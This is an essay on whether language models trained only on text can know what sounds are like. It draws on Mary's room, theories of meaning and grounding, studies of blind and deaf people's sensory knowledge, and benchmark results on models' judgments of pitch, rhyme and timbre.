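In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that she had lacked a fact, which had to be non-physical because she already knew all the physical ones. He later gave up that conclusion, but philosophers still argue about the example.

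In a version of the thought experiment about sound, Mary has been deaf from birth and knows all the acoustics. She knows the exact pitch and length of a yellowhammer's last note, how it moves the fluid in a listener's inner ear, which nerve cells respond, and that people call it wheezy. Then an operation gives her hearing, and she hears a yellowhammer sing. On Jackson's original view, she now learns a fact about what the note is like that none of her books contained.

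David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities but learns no new fact. She can now recognise the note by ear, remember it and replay it in her head. Books can't give her these abilities, but they can't teach anyone to ride a bicycle either, and nobody concludes that cycling involves facts that can't be written down. Their reply is less convincing for sounds that people can't remember. Most listeners couldn't recognise or recall one particular yellowhammer opening among the many that sound alike, yet they seem to know what it is like to hear it while it lasts.

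Other philosophers say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. An astronomer who knows that the morning star is a planet may be surprised to hear that the evening star is one, although both names stand for Venus and the fact is the same. Before Mary heard the note, she knew about the experience of hearing it under a scientific description, and now she also knows it from having it. Defenders of Jackson's argument ask how the new way of knowing can be so different without some further fact that makes it different. Dennett rejected the story itself, because he thought the song wouldn't surprise Mary if she knew *everything* physical. He thought we find this hard to believe because we can't imagine knowing so much.

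Apart from Dennett, these philosophers agree that Mary's reading left something out, but they disagree about whether it was a fact. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, a text-trained model could in principle have all the facts about a birdsong and still lack the skill of recognising it. If Mary instead learned an old fact in a new guise, as others argue, the model could have all the facts but know them only through descriptions. On either view, the model would lack what Mary gained in the hospital.

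*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) starts from Mary and tests models on ten tasks about how written language looks or sounds. In the rhyme task, a model received 50 labelled examples and had to infer that one group of word pairs rhymed and the other didn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Five of the six models scored between 47 and 57, and Anthropic's Claude V2 scored 77.5. Lee and Lim concluded that the models had a blind spot because they had learned language without senses.

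The comparison with Mary doesn't support this. A deaf Mary would do well at the rhyme task, because she could look up how dictionaries transcribe each word and compare the endings. The models that failed were missing facts or couldn't apply them, which is a different problem from hers. Another of the ten tasks was to notice whether a line ended in a punctuation mark, which doesn't require sight. The printed example of a rhyming pair, "get fat", isn't a full rhyme. The models also date from around 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about later ones.

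### Meaning as a role among other concepts

The octopus and dictionary arguments are persuasive if words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that words generally do. "Justice" has no object we could point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there aren't any. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends very little on what stamps look like. A country could issue stamps that were made of clear glass or larger than a house, and we would still call them stamps because people paid for them and attached them to things they wanted delivered.

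Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies in its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. They compare this to f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately. People can think about the equation even though few can say what force ultimately is. Text contains clues to these roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Physicists were similarly able to work out gravity from the moon's movements because gravity had produced them.

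Writing can convey much of the role of "loud", including that loud noises wake babies, drown out conversation, carry across valleys, fade with distance and damage hearing. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks other parts of a word's role, such as what a thing looks like, and they compare the octopus to people who talked sensibly about water before anyone knew it was H₂O. That comparison fits stamps better than sounds, because someone who has never seen a stamp is missing a minor part of the concept, but how a shrill note sounds is most of what people use "shrill" to convey.

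Role theories also require more than vectors that lie close together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that these theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences. From "the wren is louder than the robin" and "the robin is louder than the goldcrest", a model that has the role of "louder" should conclude that the wren is louder than the goldcrest, regardless of which birds people mention together.

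Researchers can test whether models' concepts relate to one another as ours do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a task from psychology in which people list whatever an abstract word such as "justice" brings to mind. They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, sensory and bodily experiences, and word associations, and compared the proportions for each word. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. No model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.37, while the estimated agreement between groups of people was above 0.9. When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, one of which was about sound, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. So the models could largely recover these relations when asked directly, but they didn't use them as people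 do. The listing task covered only abstract words, and the 21 models included current systems that also take images, so the study isn't a clean test of what models can learn about birdsong from text.

About half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The survey took place before the chatbots of late 2022 became popular.

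### Newman's objection

Some researchers go further than Piantadosi and Hill and argue that a model could learn from text even what words refer to. They start from the finding that the vectors for English and French words form such similar patterns that a program can line up the two sets and translate between the languages without a dictionary. Since writing reflects the world, the pattern of words may also resemble the pattern of the things they stand for. If the vectors for "cuckoo", "bittern" and "yellowhammer" are arranged like the three birds' songs, anyone with both patterns could work out which word goes with which song.

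The mathematician Max Newman had raised a difficulty for this kind of reasoning in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and nothing about the things themselves. Newman replied that a claim about bare structure is almost empty. Take ten words, with distances d between their vectors, and any ten objects at all, say ten spoons. Pair each word w with a spoon f(w) in any way you like, and define the "distance" between spoons as

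D(f(u), f(v)) = d(u, v).

The spoons now have exactly the same structure as the words. If we require only that *some* relation among the spoons has the right pattern, we learn nothing about them except that there are enough of them. Russell admitted this in a letter to Newman.

The claim gains content once someone specifies which relation among the sounds counts. For birdsong, this could be the measured difference in pitch between two songs, or how similar listeners judge them to be. There are 3,628,800 ways of pairing ten words with ten songs, and if most fit badly and the correct one fits well, the match is evidence that the words carry information about the songs. Researchers who measure structural similarity inside models rely on this reasoning. But the experimenter has chosen the relation and has the recordings. A system that has only words can't choose the relation in the same way,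 because for that system "higher in pitch than" is just another expression.

### Turning the pitch scale upside down

Structures can also match in more than one way, even when we have fixed the relation. A reader could get every comparison of pitch right and still have the scale upside down, taking "high" to mean what everyone else hears as low. The table shows this for four birds, with pitches rounded to whole octaves (doublings of frequency). Turning the scale upside down replaces each frequency f with 1,000,000/f.

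| Sound | Pitch (vibrations per second) | Octaves above 125 | Pitch after the swap | Octaves above 125 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittern's boom | 125 | 0 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Cuckoo | 500 | 2 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Yellowhammer's last note | 4,000 | 5 | 250 | 1 |
| Goldcrest | 8,000 | 6 | 125 | 0 |

The cuckoo is two octaves from the bittern both before and after the swap, and the yellowhammer is still one octave from the goldcrest. The swap preserves all six distances, as well as which bird's pitch lies between those of two others. It reverses the direction, but the reader has also exchanged the meanings of "high" and "low", so she agrees that the goldcrest sings higher than the cuckoo. She could never discover her mistake from text that contained only comparisons of pitch. The words themselves would not help either, because calling fast vibrations "high" is a convention. Persian speakers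 call such notes thin and the slow ones thick.

Real writing about sound also connects pitch to other facts. Small birds tend to sing higher than large ones, thunder is low, tightening a string raises its note, and boys' voices drop as their vocal folds grow. The reader who has the pitch scale upside down would expect the goldcrest to boom. She could exchange "small" and "large" as well to keep her scale consistent, but then a goldcrest weighing about six grams would have to be larger than a bittern weighing more than a kilogram, so she would have to reverse the numbers too. But she can't reverse their order, because there is a smallest whole number but no largest. Since high notes have more vibrations per second, the direction of the pitch scale is fixed too.

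So text can settle which end of the pitch scale is which by connecting pitch to size, tension and number. The deaf Mary knows these connections too, but they wouldn't tell her what a goldcrest sounds like. Nor would they reveal that someone had always heard fast vibrations the way other people hear slow ones. That person would call the goldcrest's song high, like everybody else, and nobody could discover the difference by talking to her. Writing does no worse here than conversation between people who can hear, who assume the song sounds the same to both of them because they have similar ears.

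### Contact through other people

The facts about strings and goldcrests help only if the words in them already refer to strings and goldcrests, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look for grounding outside the structure, in a model's history. They apply Harnad's question to vectors, asking how lists of numbers can refer to things in the world without a human interpreter to connect them. Harnad's answer is to link words to sensory images. They reject it because an image is another representation, and the link doesn't explain what makes the image refer to anything.

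On one account, a state inside a system can refer to something only if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection and has the function of doing so. Functions come from selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. This account resembles Dretske's account of belief. Text-trained models can meet the causal condition through the people who wrote the text, much as people can refer to birds they have never encountered. It is harder to say whether training a model on text could give its states the function of tracking anything besides text.

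Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that a language model's internal states can be grounded is based on the later stages of training. Suppose people compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. If one answer says that the yellowhammer's last note is long and another says it is short, the bird's actual song determines which is correct. Training therefore strengthens internal states because they track how things are, and on the theory the argument uses, this gives the states the function of doing so. More tentatively, they argue that predicting text alone can have the same effect in limited domains such as board games, because keeping track of the board is the most efficient way to predict the next move. They don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

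On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, two models with identical parameters can differ in whether their words refer to anything. If a computer set a model's parameters at random and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained model, the copy would give the same answers about nightingales, but its words wouldn't refer to nightingales. People who think understanding depends on what a system can do will find this hard to accept. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that the argument lets a fairly marginal stage of training determine whether a model's words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that simple creatures have states with meaning too, so meaning needn't come from whatever makes a model impressive.

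Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is hard to apply to birdsong. It covers only subjects on which training rewarded accuracy, and few of the people who compare answers will have listened to a yellowhammer first. If they check the answer in a field guide, training may strengthen agreement with field guides. It is also difficult to find out why training kept a particular mechanism. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) distinguishes whether a mechanism inside a system contributes to success now from whether training retained it *because* it did. In a pilot with word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence for a present contribution but couldn't establish why training had kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory depends on the answer to that second question.

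Their account also implies that a microphone doesn't guarantee grounding, which conflicts with simple versions of the robot reply. They doubt that a program trained only to match pictures with captions is grounded, because that training doesn't reward it for tracking the world beyond the matching task. The same would presumably hold for a program trained to match recordings with captions.

### What a thinker without senses could think

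Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes the argument to its extreme by imagining "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had any senses or even mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who perceives nothing and still affirms that he exists. Chalmers sees no contradiction in a pure thinker proving theorems about prime numbers, and he holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless something counts against it.

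Some psychologists, including Lawrence Barsalou, have argued that even people's abstract concepts rest on the senses. The philosopher David Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for some human concepts, but not for "two" or "therefore", and that a fact about human concepts needn't apply to other kinds of thinker. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't prove they can't.

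Chalmers thinks a pure thinker couldn't fully possess sensory concepts such as "red", "painful" or "loud". It could have them only as Mary has "red" before her release, by relying on other people's use of the word or by grasping a mathematical structure. If it could also read and write, it could know and say a great deal about particular people and substances it had never encountered, but its grasp of "loud" would remain partial. Chalmers calls such beings largely "structuralist" thinkers. The reader who has corrected her pitch scale from facts about strings and goldcrests is in this position. She knows the order and spacing of the notes and what high and low notes are associated with, but she has never heard one. Chalmers thinks adding sound files to a model might not give it the full concept either, since that may depend on whether the model has experiences at all.

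### People born without sight or hearing

In the seventeenth century, John Locke told of a blind man who had worked hard to understand colour and said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke used the story to argue that words can't convey a simple sensation to somebody who lacks the sense for it. Psychologists have since questioned blind people more systematically, and the answers suggest that words can convey more than Locke thought.

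Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper, in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), had people judge how similar pairs of colours were, either from samples or from the names alone. The judgments of people with normal colour vision produced the familiar colour circle in both conditions. People with red-green colour blindness came close to that circle when they judged the names, but produced a distorted arrangement when they judged the samples. They had therefore learned from others an arrangement that they didn't see themselves. People blind from birth also reproduced some of the order, but less regularly.

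Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested a wider range of knowledge in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). They asked 20 people blind from birth, and sighted groups of 20 and 35, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants' errors suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. For example, they judged bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

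In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Blind people had learned why things have colours better through language than they had learned the colours themselves.

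*Two Forms of Knowledge Representation in the Human Brain* (2020), a brain-scanning study by Yanchao Bi's group, compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early childhood while they thought about the colours of familiar objects. Some brain regions carried this knowledge only in sighted people, but a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe carried it in both groups. So sighted people also appear to have a store of colour knowledge that doesn't depend on having seen the colours. If text-trained models have anything comparable to human knowledge of sound, it would be more like this store than like the memory of a sound.

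Researchers have paid less attention to what deaf people know about sounds. In Vicki Hanson and Nancy McGarr's *Rhyme Generation by Deaf Adults* (1989), deaf college students wrote down rhymes for printed words. They made many mistakes, but they also found rhymes with different spellings, which they couldn't have got from the look of the words. This knowledge need not have come from text, because deaf students may have had years of speech training and lip-reading, and can feel what their tongue and lips do when they say words that rhyme. The artist Christine Sun Kim, who was born deaf, has described learning which noises count as rude by watching how hearing people react to them.

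People born blind have similar advantages over a text-trained model. They have held bananas and stroked dogs, and they have learned about size and distance by moving around. When they get something wrong, a companion can put the object into their hands. In Harnad's terms, their other senses have given them a basic vocabulary, and language only has to extend it. A model has no such vocabulary, but it has read far more descriptions than anyone could hear in a lifetime. So we might expect it to be better than a blind person at recalling that bananas are yellow, but the studies don't show whether it could match the inference about the bat.

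## What text-trained models say about sounds

Psychologists learned what blind people know about colour largely by asking them, and researchers have questioned language models about sound in much the same way. Some questions have right answers, such as which animal says "moo". Others call for a listener's judgment, such as how alike two notes are, and the researchers compare the model's replies with those of people who heard the notes.

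### Questions with right answers

*AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 6,732 written questions about sounds, with no recordings. In one of the five tasks, the model gets an imitative word such as "meow" and picks the animal from four options. In three others, it decides which of two sounds is higher, longer or louder. In the last, it answers a multiple-choice question about a scene described in text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models, next to the score from always choosing the most common answer.

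| Task | Questions | Most common answer | Qwen3-30B (text only) | Qwen3-Omni (also takes audio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal | 942 | 26.7 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning about a scene | 75 | 25.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| Which is higher | 3,625 | 52.1 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| Which is longer | 1,645 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Which is louder | 445 | 57.3 | 50.1 | 53.5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B was the best of four text-only models at naming animals and comparing pitch. It chose the right animal almost three times out of four, but its comparisons were close to guesses. On loudness and duration, it would have done better by always giving the most common answer. On pitch, it beat that baseline by five points. That margin is too large to attribute to chance over 3,625 questions, but the score is still poor.

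The most likely explanation is that people write down which animal makes which noise. Picture books and nursery rhymes put "cow" next to "moo", and a model that has stored the pair can answer the question. Hardly anyone writes that a bassoon is lower than a trumpet. Reference works do give the ranges of the musical instruments in the pitch questions, but the model has to find two facts and compare them.

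Even the scene questions, which nobody had written before, may contain in words much of what a listener would have had to hear. Ok and colleagues had one model describe recordings and another rewrite existing questions around those descriptions, and people then corrected the results. There are also so few of these questions that one lucky guess raises a score by more than a percentage point.

Never having heard a sound can't be the whole reason text-trained models fail to compare sounds, because models trained on recordings fail the same written questions. Qwen3-Omni, which takes audio as well as text, did only slightly better than text-trained models. Qwen2-Audio, an older audio-language model, did worse than Qwen3-30B on everything except loudness, and named the right animal only 31.4 per cent of the time.

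Some of the questions may also be unfair. Ok and colleagues call such tasks trivial for humans, but their results table has no human score. That hardly matters for "meow", but the right answers about loudness come from the peak levels of recordings in an existing collection. They kept pairs of sounds whose levels differed by a statistically significant amount, and with enough recordings even a small difference can be significant. The level also depends on where the microphone was. Thunder recorded from indoors may peak lower than a mouse click recorded from ten centimetres away, and a person who answered "thunder" would then be marked wrong. The duration questions have a similar problem, since how long a dog barks depends on the dog and on where the recording stops.

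The text-only models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025. Such results also go out of date quickly. *AudioBERT* (2024), which introduced the animal and pitch questions, reported low scores on both for BERT, Gemma and LLaMA. *Imagine to Hear* (March 2025) still stated that models trained only on text don't know which animal goes with an imitative word. Qwen3-30B's score of 72 per cent came later that year. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a broader set of questions that also covers music, phonetics and audio quality.

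### The imagination method

Ok and colleagues also tried to improve the scores by giving a model something like an imagined sound. They trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, to put markers around any phrase that calls for knowledge of a sound, such as "the sound of machinery". When the model writes the closing marker, it pauses while a second program, CLAP, turns the phrase into a vector. A small network converts this vector to the size the language model uses, and the model then continues its answer with the vector as an extra input.

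This process involves no sound. But CLAP's developers trained it to match written descriptions with recordings, so its vector for "the sound of a flute" reflects what flute recordings have in common. The method therefore gives the model a little of what CLAP learned from audio.

Qwen2.5's pitch score rose from 42.5 to 83.9 per cent, its animal score from 62.2 to 71.6, and its scene score from 70.7 to 82.7. Its loudness and duration scores hardly changed. Ok and colleagues explain that vectors like CLAP's mostly capture the kind of sound, and carry little information about how loud it is or how it changes over time. Having little information about timing would matter for a yellowhammer, whose song people recognise largely by its rhythm.

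Most of the gain in pitch came from ordinary training rather than from CLAP. Ok and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on the same pitch questions without CLAP's vectors, and it reached 75.3 per cent, which accounts for 33 of the 41 points. The model couldn't have memorised the answers, because the training and test questions were about different objects. It may have learned a rule, such as that smaller instruments sound higher, and applied it to what it already knew about the instruments in the test. Either way, it had learned information from text that it hadn't used in its original replies.

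The original score of 42.5 per cent is oddly low, since guessing would get about 50 per cent and always choosing the same option would get either 48 or 52. To score much lower, the model must either have had a mostly wrong idea about pitch or have often answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept. We can't tell which from the score, but neither would mean that the model knew nothing relevant.

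### Rhymes that nobody mentioned

Lee and Lim's H-Test has ten tasks, including the rhyme task. It uses labelled examples instead of direct questions, such as whether a sentence starts with a vowel, because a model can answer those step by step from memorised facts ("elephant" starts with E, and E is a vowel). The test therefore measures whether a model detects a feature that nobody has mentioned. The people who took it got everything right.

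The usual ways of improving a model did not raise the early models' low scores. Larger versions of the same models were often no better. Asking models to reason before answering generally lowered their scores. When Lee and Lim trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 extra examples of each task, its scores did not change significantly.

Two newer models did much better than their predecessors. Claude 3 Opus averaged 76.2 per cent, up from 62.2, and GPT-4o averaged 75.0, up from 52.3. The newer models' ability to take images doesn't seem to be the reason, since Lee and Lim also tested an open model to which developers had added image input, and it averaged only 54.9. They said they couldn't explain the improvement.

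In Lee and Lim's table of later scores, two newer models did worse than their predecessors on rhymes, the task about sound. GPT-4o scored 56.0, a point lower than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3 Opus scored 68.5, ten points lower than Claude 2. Both newer models improved on the nine other tasks, which concern things a reader can see on the page, such as capital letters and hyphens. The table's column headings are in the wrong order, but the columns can be identified from older results that the table repeats and that appear correctly elsewhere in the paper.

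This is weak evidence that rhyme is harder to learn from text than spelling. Each score is based on 200 questions, so a one-point drop is too small to be meaningful. If many of the supposed rhymes were as imperfect as "get fat", a model could lose marks for telling real rhymes from imperfect ones. The scores are also from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

### Judging how alike two sounds are

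Another approach doesn't require right answers. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The pairs covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note.

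The models received the stimuli as text, while the people they were compared with had heard, seen or tasted them, or in some of the older studies had at least rated or confused them in an experiment. A prompt about pitch explained the scale, gave the frequencies of three pairs of notes with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair and a blank. Each model filled in the blank ten times for each pair, and Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ten ratings. They then calculated the correlation between the model's averages and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows the highest correlation for each modality, along with some knowledge that could help a model reach it without any idea of what the stimulus is like.

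| Modality | How the prompt gave the stimuli | Best correlation | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequencies of 25 notes | 0.92 (GPT-4) | Arithmetic and music theory |
| Loudness | Decibels for 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | Subtraction |
| Colour | Computer codes for 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) | Comparing the codes |
| Consonants | 16 phonetic symbols | 0.57 (GPT-4) | Phonetics textbooks |
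| Taste | Names of 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | Words that the names share |
| Timbre | Names of 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | Families of instruments |

Western listeners generally find two notes less alike the further apart they are, but notes an octave apart sound more alike than this would predict. The models' ratings of pitch showed the same exception, a detail that made the study well known. Marjieh and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling, which places similar stimuli close together in space, to GPT-3's ratings. The notes formed a spiral in which each note lay directly above the one an octave lower. Psychologists had drawn the same spiral from people's judgments decades earlier. GPT-4's ratings of colours reproduced the colour wheel.

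*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such pictures have been controversial since 1977, when the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity doesn't obey the rules of distance. Distances are the same in both directions, but a listener may think that a starling's imitation sounds like a curlew without thinking that a curlew sounds like a starling. The spiral is a convenient summary of the ratings, but we shouldn't assume that a listener's head or the model contains anything of that shape.

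### How much of this is arithmetic

The two highest correlations for sound belong to the two modalities where the prompt consisted of numbers. This is suspicious, because a model could get a long way with a calculator. Musicians measure the distance between two notes in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano, and for frequencies f₁ and f₂ the number of semitones is

n = 12 · |log₂(f₁ / f₂)|.

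The prompt for pitch contained three example pairs of notes, 4, 9 and 15 semitones apart, whose similarity people had rated 0.74, 0.46 and 0.20. The rule "similarity = 0.95 − 0.05n", where n is the number of semitones, reproduces all three ratings to within 0.04. A program that applied this rule to the other pairs would closely match people's judgments of which notes are far apart, without any knowledge of music or of how a note sounds.

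Loudness is even simpler because the decibel scale already suits hearing, so no logarithm is needed. The eight tones lay between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels. In the examples, people's similarity score was 1 for identical tones, 0.51 for tones 1 decibel apart and 0.35 for tones 1.5 decibels apart. The formula e^(−0.7d), where d is the difference in decibels, gives almost exactly these scores. The task doesn't require a model to know how loud 74 decibels sounds.

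Arithmetic doesn't explain how the models rated notes an octave apart. None of the three examples was an octave apart, so the models must have treated octaves as an exception without being shown one. They also had to recognise that one frequency was twice the other when the prompt gave both to many decimal places. But introductions to music theory cover the fact that notes an octave apart sound alike, and such notes share a letter name. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it referred to octaves and ratios. A Mary who had been deaf from birth could have given the same ratings for the same reasons.

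The colour codes help a model in a similar way. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, and engineers chose those three because of how human eyes work. As the colour goes from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, the three amounts change in a loop, so the codes already contain part of the colour wheel.

Consonants are a better test of knowledge about sound than pitches, because their similarity can't be calculated by subtraction. GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 with people's consonant ratings is more impressive than it looks, because people disagreed a good deal with each other. The average ratings from two halves of the group had a correlation of only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4 therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other in both cases. When Marjieh and colleagues mapped its ratings, consonants formed in the same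 part of the mouth appeared close together. Phonetics textbooks also group consonants this way, and consonants with similar articulation often sound similar, so GPT-4 may have reached the listeners' answers through facts about how consonants are formed.

The model can't have learned the listeners' ratings of pitch and consonants from its training data, because Marjieh and colleagues had only recently collected them. The other four sets of judgments came from earlier publications. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023) pointed out in *The language of sounds unheard* that the loudness and timbre data were published in 1978 and 2018, before the models' training cutoff, and asked whether this had raised the correlations.

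Marjieh and colleagues present their correlations as a lower bound on how much about perception someone can recover from language. That seems right if "perception" means how people's judgments relate to each other. Text contains the rules that make such judgments predictable and the exceptions to them, and the models could apply both to pairs nobody had written about. For sound, this counts as knowing facts and giving answers whose structure matches that of people's judgments. It doesn't show that the model would think of octaves without a prompt that gave it frequencies to compare.

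GPT-4 had also trained on images, but there is little evidence that the images helped. Its correlation exceeded the other two models' average by 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for pitch, which pictures don't show. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attributed the improvement to better training on text.

They also had GPT-4 name 330 colours from their codes in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. GPT-4 used the word for light blue for 33 colours and the word for dark blue for 18, while Russian speakers used them for 26 and 29. The codes were the same in both languages, so comparing codes can't explain the difference. GPT-4 must have learned something about how Russian and English speakers divide the colours. Its agreement with English speakers was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, lower than the roughly 0.73 between two groups of English speakers.

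### Describing an oboe

Timbre produced the lowest correlation. It is also the modality most like birdsong, because no single number captures it and people describe it with words borrowed from other senses, such as "bright" and "rough". Siedenburg and Saitis studied timbre in more detail, using ratings from 540 people who had listened to eight orchestral instruments playing low, middle and high notes and rated each sound on 20 scales. The scales included "deep, thick, heavy", "nasal, buzzy, pinched" and "watery, fluid". In February 2023, Siedenburg and Saitis gave ChatGPT the names of the instruments and asked it for the same ratings in 50 separate conversations. The human ratings had only just appeared, so they weren't in its training data.

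ChatGPT's average ratings correlated with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. The correlations were highest for "deep, thick, heavy" (0.86) and "sparkling, brilliant, bright" (0.81). They were not reliably above zero for the other eight scales, which included "muted, veiled" and "projecting, commanding, powerful". The prompt stated whether each note was low or high, so a model can do well on the "deep" and "bright" scales by associating low notes with "deep" and high notes with "bright", as people do, without distinguishing an oboe from a French horn.

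The most revealing scale is "brassy, metallic", where the typical correlation between two listeners' ratings was close to zero, but between two ChatGPT conversations it was 0.72. ChatGPT presumably gave high ratings to the instruments that people call brass, while the listeners had to decide how brassy each sound seemed to them.

Siedenburg and Saitis also looked at how the scales relate to each other, for example whether people who find a sound shrill also tend to find it nasal. A statistical method reduced the 20 scales to three underlying dimensions for both people and ChatGPT, but the two sets of dimensions didn't match. Their correlation was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from chance. This analysis is not very reliable with only 24 sounds, but it suggests that ChatGPT could use several of the words as people do without relating the words to each other as people do.

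The listeners may have relied on more than their ears. Siedenburg and Saitis mention earlier findings that people's judgments of how similar two instruments sound depend partly on what they know about the instruments. The 20 scales also came from a study in which people imagined the sounds. So some of what ChatGPT shares with the listeners may be knowledge that the listeners also got from language.

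### How much a word has to do with hearing

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked at words in general, comparing how models and people rated about 4,442 of them. The human ratings came from two collections, one by 829 people and the other by 3,500. Seven of the 18 scales covered properties such as how pleasant or how concrete a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, also trained on images.

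Xu and colleagues measured how well pairs of people agreed with each other on each scale, then how well each model agreed with individual people. On the seven general scales, the models agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with each other in 16 of 28 cases. The same was true in only 4 of 24 cases for the senses, all of them from GPT-4, and in 2 of 20 for movement.

Xu and colleagues compared how well models agree with people to how well people agree with each other. They expressed the gap in standard deviations, so a larger number means the model did worse. GPT-4's gap was 1.11 for hearing and 0.30 or less for every other sense. On sight and touch, it agreed with individual people better than they did with each other. But hearing doesn't seem to be especially hard to learn from text. GPT-3.5's gap was 1.49 for hearing, 2.26 for smell and 2.79 for taste. Hearing stands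 out in GPT-4 because the gaps for the other senses shrank much more.

Xu and colleagues suggest that images were responsible for GPT-4's improvement, since it improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. This relationship accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in its improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. But GPT-4's gap for taste also fell, from 2.79 to 0.05, although photographs do not convey flavour. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to separate their effects.

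These ratings measure how strongly a concept is tied to hearing, not what it sounds like. A person will probably rate both "thunder" and "squeak" high for hearing, because hearing is how we experience them. A model that does the same has registered that sound matters to both concepts, but it may not have registered that thunder is low and rumbling. Good ratings would therefore be weak evidence that a model represents the sounds, and poor ratings would not rule out that it contains quite a lot of information about them.

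Newer models do better on such scales. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 identified the sense most important to a word more than 80 per cent of the time, though all the models' ratings still differed from people's more than people's differed from each other's. In the rating task of Chlapanis and colleagues, two models from 2026 correlated well with people on the five scales for the senses, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.87 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.88. Their ratings of movement correlated much less, at 0.39 and 0.12.

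Chlapanis and colleagues report a human ceiling of 0.89 in the main text of their paper, but in the appendix they calculate it scale by scale and get an average of 0.78. If the lower figure is correct, the best model, at 0.76, has almost reached the human ceiling on this task.

Text alone also seems to be enough for high scores on the senses. Qwen3 8B, which handles only text, reached 0.81. The related Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images, reached only 0.30, so adding images does not guarantee a high score. Size mattered more in other families. Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. A researcher who tested only the smaller version might have concluded that text can't teach a model which words relate to the senses.

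Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the much larger gap in their listing task is specific to abstract words, but their results for 119 concrete words don't quite support that. The best correlation was 0.53, compared with a human ceiling of at least 0.92. So a model may rate "trumpet" high for hearing and still list a different mix of associations than a person would. Similarly, in the H-Test, models could state facts about letters that they failed to identify in the examples.

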